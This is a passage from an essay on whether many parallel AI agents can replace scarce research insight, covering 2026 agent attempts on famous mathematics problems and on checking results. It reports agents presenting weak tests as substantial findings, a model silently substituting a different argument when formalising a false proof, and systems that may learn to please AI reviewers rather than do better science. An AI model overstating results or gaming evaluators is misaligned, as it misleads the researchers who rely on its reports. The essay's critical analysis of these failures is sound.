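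Mixing models or assigning them different characters may also help. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the number of agents matters less than the number of "effective channels", or sources of information that don't repeat one another. If each channel supplies a share α of the information still missing, K channels leave a share (1−α)^K missing. With an α of 0.3, two different agents leave 49% missing, while sixteen agents that reason alike count as one channel and leave 70% missing.

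In their experiments, two different agents could match or beat sixteen identical ones. The agents, which ran on small models from 2023 and 2024, answered test questions and combined their answers by voting or debate. Results from Kim, Garg and colleagues suggest that today's best models may gain less from mixing, because models' mistakes overlap more as the models become more accurate.

Copies can also keep separate memories. If each group reads only its own notes and results, its ideas are less likely to drift towards those of the other groups. This may partly explain why ten small teams beat one large team in Wang and colleagues' experiments, though the teams were not set up to test it.

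Sutskever suggested that seeing one another's work could make copies more varied, since an agent that knows a rival is trying one approach has a reason to try another. Park and colleagues made this a rule for agents sharing a log, but Wang and colleagues' forum had no such rule, and agents there quickly copied good solutions. So whether shared information makes copies more varied seems to depend on what they are told to do with it.

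### Does variety cost quality?

In Ibrahim and colleagues' tests, variety did not seem to lower quality. The instruction to stand out raised the average quality score by 0.25 to 0.38 standard deviations, depending on the model, and increased token use by only about 10%. But programs scored the output, and for slogans the score measured how rarely the slogans shared phrases, which is close to measuring variety itself. Schaeffer and colleagues did not check whether their more varied metaphors were good.

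Nobody in these studies carried out the more varied ideas as research projects. This matters because copies may avoid an approach for a good reason, and telling some of them to try it anyway could lower the average quality of their work. A laboratory that keeps only the best result can accept a somewhat lower average. In the example with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, suppose that assigning different approaches lowers the correlation from 0.75 to 0.5 while the overall spread stays the same. With 100 attempts, this is worthwhile if the average falls by less than 7.8 points, but with ten attempts the limit is 4.8 points. Variety is therefore worth more to a laboratory that can test many ideas than to one that can write thousands but test only ten.

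## Can many copies make up for scarce insight?

A laboratory with a thousand ideas and enough chips to test ten has to guess which ten are best. Research taste includes guessing well and choosing which problems to work on. It matters in small decisions too. After two failed reactions, a chemist with good taste may see that the third will also fail and spend the month on something else, while a colleague with the same training keeps going.

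If Amodei is right that a tiny number of researchers make most of the major discoveries, excellent taste is probably rare. Copying would make up for this scarcity if many copies with ordinary taste could match a few people with excellent taste.

### Insight as search and insight as quality

On one view, an insight is an idea that turns out to work, and anybody who tries enough ideas will find one. Taste then only shortens the search. Suppose that one in 200 of an ordinary researcher's ideas will work, compared with one in ten of an outstanding researcher's. The ordinary researcher needs 200 tests per success on average, and the outstanding one needs ten. Twenty ordinary copies working in parallel would therefore make discoveries as fast as one outstanding researcher, but they would use twenty times as many tests. The extra 190 tests per discovery hardly matter if each costs a dollar, but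 they add $190 million if each requires training a model for a million dollars.

On the other view, weaker minds can't reach some insights, however many of them there are. Bostrom's quality superintelligence is the extreme case. In a more everyday example, Tadepalli doubts that any number of first-year students could match Alec Radford. A researcher who lacks a concept can't come up with an idea that depends on it, no matter how often she tries. Weaker researchers may also fail to recognise a success, or ignore an odd measurement that a better scientist would follow up.

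Whether many copies can make up for scarce insight depends largely on how soon researchers can tell that a choice was right. Suppose a discovery takes five correct choices in a row, and an outstanding researcher gets each one right half the time and an ordinary researcher a tenth of the time. If they can test each choice before making the next, the outstanding researcher needs about 10 tries and the ordinary one about 50, so a handful of ordinary copies could keep up. But if they can't tell whether any choice was right until all five are in place, the outstanding researcher succeeds once in 32 attempts and the ordinary one once in 100,000. Matching one outstanding researcher would then take more than 3,000 ordinary copies.

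### When a star scientist dies

If a few people matter a lot, their fields should suffer when they are gone. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang tested this in *Superstar Extinction* (2010), using 112 eminent life scientists who died early and unexpectedly. Sudden deaths make a good test because their timing is unrelated to how promising the research was. After the deaths, the scientists' collaborators published 5% to 8% less, adjusted for quality, and the decline lasted. The size of the decline depended more on how similar a collaborator's research topics were to the star's than on whether they worked in the same place, which suggests that the survivors had lost a source of ideas.

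In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied how whole fields changed after a star scientist died. The star's collaborators published much less in the field, but other scientists published about 8% more. The extra papers were unusually likely to be highly cited, and many came from people who had not worked in the field before. Eminent scientists apparently help those around them but discourage outsiders with different ideas.

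Both studies measured a star's effect on other people and left out the star's own discoveries, so neither shows how many ordinary scientists one star is worth. Filling a field with copies of its best researcher would supply more of that person's ideas, but the second study suggests it might also keep even more newcomers away.

### How many ordinary researchers equal one excellent one?

Forecasters often model better minds as an equivalent number of researchers. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, uses differences among people to estimate how many extra researchers would speed up progress as much as making every existing researcher slightly better. In one of his examples, raising ability by one standard deviation or tripling the number of researchers makes progress 1.5 times as fast. This corresponds to a parallelization exponent (λ) of about 0.37.

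Davidson then assumes that each further standard deviation speeds up progress by another factor of 1.5. Four of them would make progress about five times as fast, which the model would count as 81 times as many researchers. He accepts that perhaps no number of average people could match one super-genius, and he considers it extremely unrealistic that literal copies would keep helping at the same rate without limit. He keeps the assumption because most of the "copies" in his model stand for better minds, which he does expect to keep helping. The conversion is therefore a way to express better minds as a number of researchers, and it doesn't imply that a laboratory could replace a genius with many average people.

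A survey of AI researchers for AI 2027 gives another way to estimate the exchange rate. It put the gain from replacing a staff of median researchers with a staff of top ones at 6.25 times. At a λ of 0.4, a laboratory would need

6.25^(1/0.4) ≈ 98

times as many median researchers for the same gain. At a λ of 0.75 it would need about 12 times as many, and at 0.14 about 480,000 times as many. Forecasters have used all three values, so the exchange rate is about as uncertain as λ itself.

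Comparisons among people may also underestimate what a better mind adds. Davidson takes seriously the argument that the cleverest mind in the world would find many ideas that are easy for it but were nearly impossible for everyone before it, so others would not have found them already. A median researcher who becomes a top one benefits much less, because other top researchers are already looking for the same ideas.

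The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, calculates useful research by multiplying the number of experiments a company can run by its taste, or how well it chooses them. Copies that write code can raise the number of experiments only until chips run short. Better taste makes every experiment more valuable without requiring more chips.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run

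The largest published attempt to solve a hard problem with many agents took place in September 2026 and concerned the Navier–Stokes equations. For about ninety years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether these equations allow a smooth three-dimensional fluid flow to break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems. The official problem description allows four kinds of solution. Versions A and B require a proof that flows always stay smooth, while C and D require an example of a breakdown and allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid.

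Since 28 August, OpenAI had been training a new model that it described as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems. They decided to try the new model on all the open ones and a few other important problems.

The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI divided them into groups of various sizes, and agents could message others in their group. Groups received different versions of each problem, so some tried to prove that fluids always flow smoothly while others looked for a case where the flow stops being smooth.

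The researchers also gave the agents some easier problems, including the same question for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity (the internal friction that makes honey flow slowly). Nearly 100 agents showed in about 50 hours that such a fluid can break down even with no outside force. The result surprised the researchers, who concluded that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising of the large problems. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution to start from. The model was still in training, and the researchers switched the agents to a better version when one became available.

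They encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group, and wrote new prompts based on them. The group that solved the problem received such guidance and ran about 10,000 agents at once. It finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents had started, and GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it. In the solution, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that spirals inwards, stretches and speeds up without limit.

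If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have put in

10,000 × 88 = 880,000 agent-hours

At 2,000 hours a year, that is 440 working years. This is an upper limit for the winning group, since many of the agents joined from other problems. The agents used roughly 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes, which equals nearly 2,200 years of human thinking at Epoch AI's rate for converting tokens to thinking time. They also sent 2.7 million messages. By comparison, the Euler result took at most 5,000 agent-hours, or two and a half working years.

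### How much of the success came from numbers?

OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to solve a problem that had been open for ninety years, but that doesn't show how many agents were needed. OpenAI reported no attempt at Navier–Stokes with 1,000 agents, or with 100, starting from the same Euler solution. Its groups varied in size, but it did not publish how each size performed. A thousand agents might have taken a week, taken the same 88 hours, or never solved the problem.

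The Euler result suggests that the model's ability mattered a great deal. Fewer than a hundred agents solved a famous open problem, and a well-funded university group with access to the model could afford that many at ordinary prices. The model also improved partway through the larger run, so some of the progress may have come from the better version. A fair test would have been to run 10,000 copies of an older model on the same task with the same instructions.

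People made several of the decisions that call for taste. They chose the problems, noticed that the Euler result made Navier–Stokes more promising, moved agents to it and decided when groups should exchange ideas. Having many agents did replace taste in one respect, because the researchers could start many problems at once and see where the agents made progress. A single mathematician has to commit to a problem much earlier. In this case, though, experts had a good idea of which problem would be solved. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes the mathematician Martin Hairer, who said everyone had agreed that Navier–Stokes would be the next Millennium problem to be solved.

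They expected this largely because two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had found a new approach. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that most of the field was using computer simulations to search for flows that might break down. In his 2021 doctoral dissertation, supervised by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa developed a method without computers. It adds together an infinite series of layers, each a well-behaved solution of the equations, to form a cascade that breaks down.

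By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had used their method to produce a breakdown in a version of the Euler equations. The remaining difficulty was the outside force, which the prize problem requires to be smooth. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was rough. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's proof relied heavily on the pair's work and overcame this difficulty. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called the pair the heroes of the story.

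So two people chose the unusual direction and started the work, and the agents finished it. That last part could still have been very hard, and many mathematicians would have been proud to do it. But it is closer to a search with a known goal than to inventing a new approach.

A count of failures would better show how much it helps to run many agents. If nineteen groups of 10,000 agents had failed for each one that succeeded, large groups would look much less impressive. The mathematician Terence Tao complained that AI companies rarely disclose the approaches that did not work, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery*. OpenAI's token counts do show that more than half of the agents' output went to problems other than Navier–Stokes. Euler was the only one of those problems for which the company announced a solution that day.

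### Two mathematicians with the same idea

The rumour that prompted OpenAI's attempt was about Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who worked on the project in his spare time. They had taken up Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method with help from both companies' AI models. Buckmaster said progress was slow for most of a year and then very fast from mid-August. On 7 September, the night before OpenAI's announcement, they released proofs that three sets of equations, including the Euler equations, can break down under a smooth force.

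Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard about their progress and adopted the same method. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* reports his claim that "almost nobody" else was working on this approach. He and Alpöge had also kept drafts in Codex. Free Press Journal reports that Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on those sessions and said he did not get a clear answer.

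OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release, and that nobody had accessed the pair's user data to solve the problem. It could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models, but thought this unlikely. It credited the pair with being first to solve the Euler problem with an outside force, and pointed out that its own Euler proof needs no such force. According to Scientific American, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck told reporters that the company's model had solved Euler by totally different means, though its Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method to the pair's.

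The dispute affects how much of the insight can be credited to the agents. A hint about the right method could have saved them a lot of searching. Even a rumour that somebody has solved a problem is useful, because it makes a large effort seem worth the expense. But OpenAI gave its groups all four versions of the problem, so some agents would have looked for a breakdown with an outside force anyway. Outsiders can't determine what the model had learned in training.

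Buckmaster and Alpöge's work is evidence that a small team with good direction can make substantial progress. The two of them solved one version of the Euler problem with commercially available AI models, while OpenAI used nearly 100 copies of a stronger model to solve another. In November the pair posted a 79-page paper claiming a breakdown in the Navier–Stokes equations with no outside force. A few days later, Hindustan Times reported that nobody outside the team had yet said they had confirmed it.

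### The Riemann hypothesis, with and without a guide

In 2026, Anthropic's models twice tried to solve another Millennium problem, the Riemann hypothesis, first with almost no direction from people and then with a mathematician choosing the approach. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The zeros are the inputs at which the function equals zero, and they are closely connected to how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers.

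In the first attempt, in August, an unreleased version of Claude tried 650 ideas, all of which failed. It had 60 subordinate agents to help check its approaches, and people did little more than encourage it to keep going, according to Scientific American. The attempt did lead to progress on a related question. Earlier mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie on the line, and Anthropic reported that Claude raised this lower bound to 67.2%. James Maynard, a mathematician at the University of Oxford, saw no way for any of Claude's approaches to prove the hypothesis itself.

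On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof a day later. Alpöge says he chose the approach. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that he started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler part of mathematics. Stepanov's proof uses a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers, so Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations.

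Claude then worked out how long the chain had to be. International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) gives the length as the square root of X, a quantity in the argument. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end, and he admitted he was not yet an expert on the parts it contributed.

The two attempts seem to favour taste, but they differed in other ways that could explain the results. In the first, hundreds of ideas without a human guide produced an advance on a side question. In the second, one person's choice of a starting point led to a proof. The second attempt came three months later, may have used a stronger version of Claude, and lasted much longer, with steps that Alpöge dated across October and November. The account of who did what is also Alpöge's own recollection of working with Claude, and he is employed by the company that makes it.

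According to Hindustan Times, Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, defended Alpöge by comparing the proof to a book that Alpöge had found in a library of every possible book. Calegari took the image from another mathematician, Daniel Litt. It fits the idea of insight as search and shows why search needs direction. Nearly every book in such a library is nonsense, so a million readers picking at random would almost certainly find nothing. They could use Lean to confirm that a book contains a proof, but not to decide which books to open.

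### Ten Balabans

The physicist Edward Witten suggested that at least one famous problem, the Yang–Mills problem, had lacked only enough people of the right kind. It concerns equations that physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Solving it requires proving that the theory makes mathematical sense, or "exists", and that it predicts no massless particles, a property known as the mass gap. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved existence, building on methods that the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s.

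Witten, who helped write the official description of the problem, told Mint that Balaban's programme had no obvious obstacles but was very complicated. He believed "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s." This closely fits the argument for copying researchers, since the plan was sound but required a huge amount of difficult work that only one person could do. Witten thought the mass gap was different because nobody had left comparable methods for an AI to build on, and he guessed a solution was pretty far off.

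Witten's remark is an opinion about something that never happened. Ten Balabans would have had to divide a long argument whose later parts depend on earlier ones. They would also all have been exceptional mathematicians, so the remark supports copying an outstanding mind but doesn't suggest that a hundred ordinary postdocs would have finished the work.

A committee of five physicists convened by OpenAI concluded that the company's model had solved the existence part of the prize problem. But Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, wrote in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that claims to have solved half of the problem are untrue. In the material, he saw few of the new ideas he thinks the subject needs.

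The official description made a similar distinction years earlier. As quoted in Woit's *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), it said that mathematicians could probably extend known methods to construct the theory in a space of limited size, but that there were no known methods for extending the construction to unlimited space or for proving a mass gap that holds however large the space is. If Woit is right, the agents have so far succeeded mainly on the part that experts already had some idea how to do. The official problem requires unlimited space, so the model has gone beyond that part if the committee is right.

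### Research without a score or a proof checker

The mathematical problems had precise statements, and Lean could check a finished proof. A scientist usually has to decide what would count as an answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions that require this decision.

The test used two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public, so an agent could not look up the findings. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 received the central question of each paper and had six days to write its own. It had chips for experiments, full internet access and $3,000 of model usage. Each paper's original researchers, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the agent's paper as they would any conference submission.

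The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Both papers did best on originality, scoring 3 and 2 out of 4. The agents had proposed directions close to the ones the human researchers had taken, but they tested them on small datasets they had picked by hand or made up, got negative results and abandoned the ideas. Their papers presented these weak tests as substantial findings.

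Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. They asked AI reviewers for comments through dozens of rounds of revision but never got a recommendation to accept. They added caveats instead of redesigning the research. Both finished with hours to spare and more than half of their model budget unspent.

With so much unspent, the agents were clearly not short of labour, and giving each one more helpers would probably have changed little. Running many separate attempts might have worked better. The AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised, so a laboratory could have asked the AI reviewers to pick the best of a hundred papers. Nobody tried this, and it would help only if at least one of the hundred was good.

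The evidence comes from three runs. In one of them, Kirgis and colleagues repeated a question with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. If each run had a one-in-five chance of producing an acceptable paper, three failures in a row would still happen about half the time. The reviewers knew an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred the methods they had chosen themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. Still, low scores from people who know a question well are better evidence about taste than a high benchmark score.

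*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program in the same month, had nearly the opposite result. AI agents looked for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of a model, including deception, flattering users, and giving in to prompts designed to get around safety rules. For each one, the agents proposed training methods and data, tried them, and measured the results on public benchmarks, while keeping the model's general abilities largely intact.

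The researchers also gave 28 experienced people up to eight hours to design methods for the same benchmarks. The best of the agents' methods did better than theirs. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, while the people closed 20%. The agents' methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

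The comparison was uneven because the people had to submit a method without trying it first, whereas the agents could test one version after another. It therefore shows the value of repeated testing more clearly than it shows whose ideas were better. It is more telling that starting from the human researchers' ideas did not improve the agents' final results. With a reliable score after each attempt, the agents could apparently find a good direction without an experienced person suggesting one.

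In April, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) had described a forerunner of the August study, on how to supervise models that are cleverer than people. Kirgis and colleagues list that work among the many studies in which a program can score every attempt. In the August study, too, other people had already decided which failures mattered and built the benchmarks for measuring them. The agents never had to decide for themselves what evidence would answer the question, which is the kind of choice that went wrong in the NeurIPS test.

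## How much of the extra output becomes usable knowledge?

The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' test wrote two complete papers, but the reviewers rejected both. To turn a manuscript into knowledge, somebody also has to check that the result is right, pick it out from everything else, understand what it means and use it in further work. Once copies make the writing easy, the slowest of these remaining steps limits how fast research produces knowledge.

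Suppose that agents write N papers a week, experts have time to check C papers, and a share g of the papers they check are right and worth having. The field then gains

g × min(N, C)

good results a week, where min(N, C) is the smaller of the two numbers. If agents write 20 papers, experts can check ten and half are good, the field gains five results. If agents write 2,000, it still gains five, and the pile of unchecked papers grows by 1,990 a week. Choosing more carefully which papers to check could raise the gain to ten at most. People do sometimes use unchecked results, but they risk building on mistakes.

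### More activity than results

According to Naam, researchers at OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens each but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If tokens measured research effort and experiments measured progress, the parallelization exponent would be about 0.1. Neither is a good measure, though. A shortage of chips can limit the number of experiments, and the extra tokens may have gone into designing better ones. But not every experiment produces a finding, so the number of useful results might have risen even less.

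Software shows a similar gap at a later stage. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. They are the closest of the three measures to actual use, although they also depend on how much new software people want.

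Finding a result can now cost less than paying an expert to read it. In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presents ten results on long-standing open problems. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's statement that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at an earlier model's prices. That is about $200 per result, or four hours of an expert's time at $50 an hour. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help. The $2,000 doesn't include failed attempts on problems the model didn't solve.

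### Thirty-five laboratories of agents

From 19 August to 12 November 2026, alphaXiv, which runs a website for discussing research papers, hosted a community of AI agents that did research and reviewed one another's work. iXBT's *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* reports that 35 laboratories took part, some of them connected with Stanford, MIT and ETH Zurich. People set the general directions and budgets and paid for the computing. The agents formed hypotheses, ran experiments on computers and wrote 936 manuscripts with code and data attached, about eleven a day. They also exchanged nearly 9,500 messages in 229 chats, where they reported failed experiments and withdrew mistaken claims.

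One laboratory started a *Journal of Agent Research*, with agents as authors, editors and reviewers. The reviewers read the code as well as the text and reran experiments on the original data, so they caught errors that a reader of the manuscript would have missed.

The organisers had two AI judges score 202 of the agents' papers and comparable recent preprints by people, without telling the judges which were which.

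| Criterion | Agents' papers (out of 10) | People's papers |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Evidence supports the claims | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The agents' lead in rigour is about five times as large as the human lead in novelty, but this may be because AI judges are biased towards the way other AI models write. The agents' novelty scores may also be too high, since judges who score papers one by one can miss repetition across them, like the repetition among Si and colleagues' ideas. iXBT reports that the agents often chose familiar topics and made small changes to existing tests.

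Another result from the trial raises doubts about judging papers by reading them. Kiến Thức, a Vietnamese news site, reports that running code to test important criticisms overturned the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases. The report doesn't make clear whether these were the papers' conclusions or the reviewers', so agents had either published many false findings or wrongly condemned many sound papers. Either way, finding the errors required running the code. The 156 cases had all drawn serious criticism, so they don't imply that half of the 936 manuscripts were wrong.

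The trial covered only research that agents can do on a computer. According to Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học*, the laboratories themselves reported how much people had helped, and nobody fully verified this. alphaXiv published its report on 19 November without peer review. The company has an interest in the outcome because investors have funded it to build tools for AI research (alphaXiv, 2025). After the twelve weeks, people still had to go through the manuscripts and decide which results deserved attention.

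### 722 manuscripts in one day

Results can be verified better in mathematics than in any other science, so it should be the easiest field in which to turn many manuscripts into knowledge. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. An unreleased model wrote most of the manuscripts.

IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, about one family of results for every eleven problems. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately, and an answer to a 1940s question about operator algebras. An average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which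 anyone can subscribe to.

Checking takes much longer. If an expert needs one 40-hour week per manuscript, checking 722 manuscripts would take 28,880 hours, or more than 14 working years. A hard paper can easily take months to check.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. One contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two depended on a construction from it. The company also revised fourteen others, repairing proofs in some and correcting claims or a citation in others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the sign error. Nobody could have checked all 722 manuscripts in a day, so three withdrawals don't establish a low error rate. The error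 also shows why checking has to keep up with production, since agents that build on one another's unchecked papers can spread a single mistake through many of them.

By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but some of the unformalised proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. OpenAI had acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that research-level proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

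Selecting the important results is a separate job. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts related to his field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found it overwhelming just to go through the abstracts, which fill about 40 pages.

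Some experts who found a result they cared about could not follow it. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University said a senior colleague had tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and told her that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it "straight into the bin". Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage. Others were more positive. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better, and Michael Douglas of Harvard said their release had begun a new era for mathematics. Both groups could be right, since a badly written paper can contain a true and important theorem.

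Even a correct solution may not be new. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had actually found published solutions that the list's keeper, Thomas Bloom, did not know about. Finding them was useful because they were hard to locate, but it added no new theorem. Lean can't detect this kind of mistake because it checks only whether a proof is correct.

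### What a Lean proof certifies

To check a theorem with Lean, a mathematician or an AI model writes its statement and proof as code. Someone must also confirm that the code contains no extra assumptions and no "sorry", a keyword that lets an author leave a gap in the proof.

Until recently, people rarely checked new research this way because it took so much work. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, calls writing formal proofs "excruciatingly tedious". However, GPT-6 Astra wrote and checked the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution in about a fifth of the time the agents took to find the solution.

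But the Lean proof can differ from the written proof that people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, explain how this happens. The model starts with a theorem stated in Lean and a proof written in English. It drafts a Lean proof using the English proof as a guide, then revises the draft until Lean accepts it. Nothing in this process checks whether the final draft still follows the English proof. If the English proof is wrong, the model can succeed only by finding a different argument.

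They demonstrate this with a school-level example. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, because it equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). The researchers gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof, which claimed that the polynomial equals (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to turn the argument into Lean. The false formula gives −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial is 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct formula. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the code might conclude that the original argument was sound.

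Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. In one step, the paper limits the size of a function and its derivatives (its rates of change, their rates of change, and so on) using the derivatives of another function. The paper claims that this takes four more derivatives of the second function than of the first. The closest Lean theorem requires five, so it proves a weaker statement. In another step, about the fluid's pressure, the Lean code reaches a different bound by a different method.

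The researchers do not claim the written proof is wrong. Lean still certifies the final theorem because the code has its own complete chain of steps. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen believes the code represents a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI said its models might have produced two distinct proofs. By early November, two months after the announcement, mathematicians were still trying to understand how the solution works. The mismatch matters to them because the paper is the version they can learn from, and it still needs ordinary peer review.

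Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving an ambiguity can require the answer to a problem that no computer can solve. This result concerns the worst cases, so it gives little indication of how often such ambiguities occur in ordinary papers. Human translators would presumably get stuck on the same ambiguities.

### A proof that its judges do not fully understand

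The Yang–Mills proof shows a wider gap between checking a result and understanding it. OpenAI announced the proof on 26 October but gave it only to its committee of five physicists, who said on 10 November that they were satisfied. Mint reports that they had checked that the statement in Lean matches the mathematical problem, and relied on Lean to verify the proof itself. They published the code, which runs to about a million lines. The written proof is 1,147 pages long, and the committee wrote that "we do not claim to fully understand" it. OpenAI had not yet released the written proof when Mint reported this in November.

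Checking the statement this way makes sense because a theorem's statement is far shorter than its proof, and a mistake in it would lead Lean to certify a proof of a different theorem. Five people could check the statement in two weeks, whereas reading a million lines of code would have taken them years. But after Bastounis and colleagues' findings, it isn't safe to assume that the code also shows the 1,147 pages are correct.

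How much this matters depends on what people want from a proof. People who want to use the theorem as a step in another argument only need to know that it is true, and an agent writing in Lean could cite it directly. But mathematicians also study proofs for methods that might work elsewhere. Edward Witten called the result a very important milestone but thought it was unlikely to change how physicists work, because they already trusted the theory. For them, much of the value would have to come from new methods, which they can't learn without seeing the proof.

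### Can copies do the checking?

Checking is also research work, so a laboratory could assign half its copies to it. If copies checked as well as experts, C would grow along with N and the queue would disappear.

Checking has worked best where the checker can run something. Lean runs the proof, and the alphaXiv reviewers reran the experiments. Copies can also compare documents quickly. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra whether the pressure argument in the Navier–Stokes paper matched the Lean code, it described the differences in about three minutes. However, the researchers had told it which step to examine, and they found confirming the differences by hand slow and delicate.

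Copies have been less reliable when they only read and give an opinion. Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the best-known of the 722 results, and the model called it "a serious hallucination". The model may have been right, but a mathematician would still have to check the proof to find out.

Some claims about the quality of AI research rest entirely on opinions of this kind. *ScientistTwo* (2026) describes a system that writes whole papers, and cites high acceptance rates from automated reviewers as evidence of their quality. The system also uses simulated peer review to improve its drafts, so it may learn to get better reviews without doing better science. At Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers written mainly by AI, a prizewinning paper examined whether an agent could fool AI reviewers with bad research. Smithsonian magazine's *A New Conference Presented Scientific Papers Written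 and Reviewed by A.I* reports that AI reviewers there cut 315 submissions to 80, and that human reviewers then helped choose the final 48. The AI reviewers made most of the rejections, but people still had to read every paper that might be accepted.

Copies of one model may also miss the same errors. Suppose each copy overlooks 20% of errors. If their failures were independent, three copies would together overlook only 0.8%. But if the model can never detect half of the errors it overlooks, a thousand copies will still overlook 10%. A different model might catch some of them. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026), a reviewer from another model family reran each study from its records before the first agent revised the paper. All five runs produced papers whose results others can recompute. Here too, AI reviewers judged the papers to be at or near the standard of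 a workshop, a minor scientific meeting, but they had only read them.

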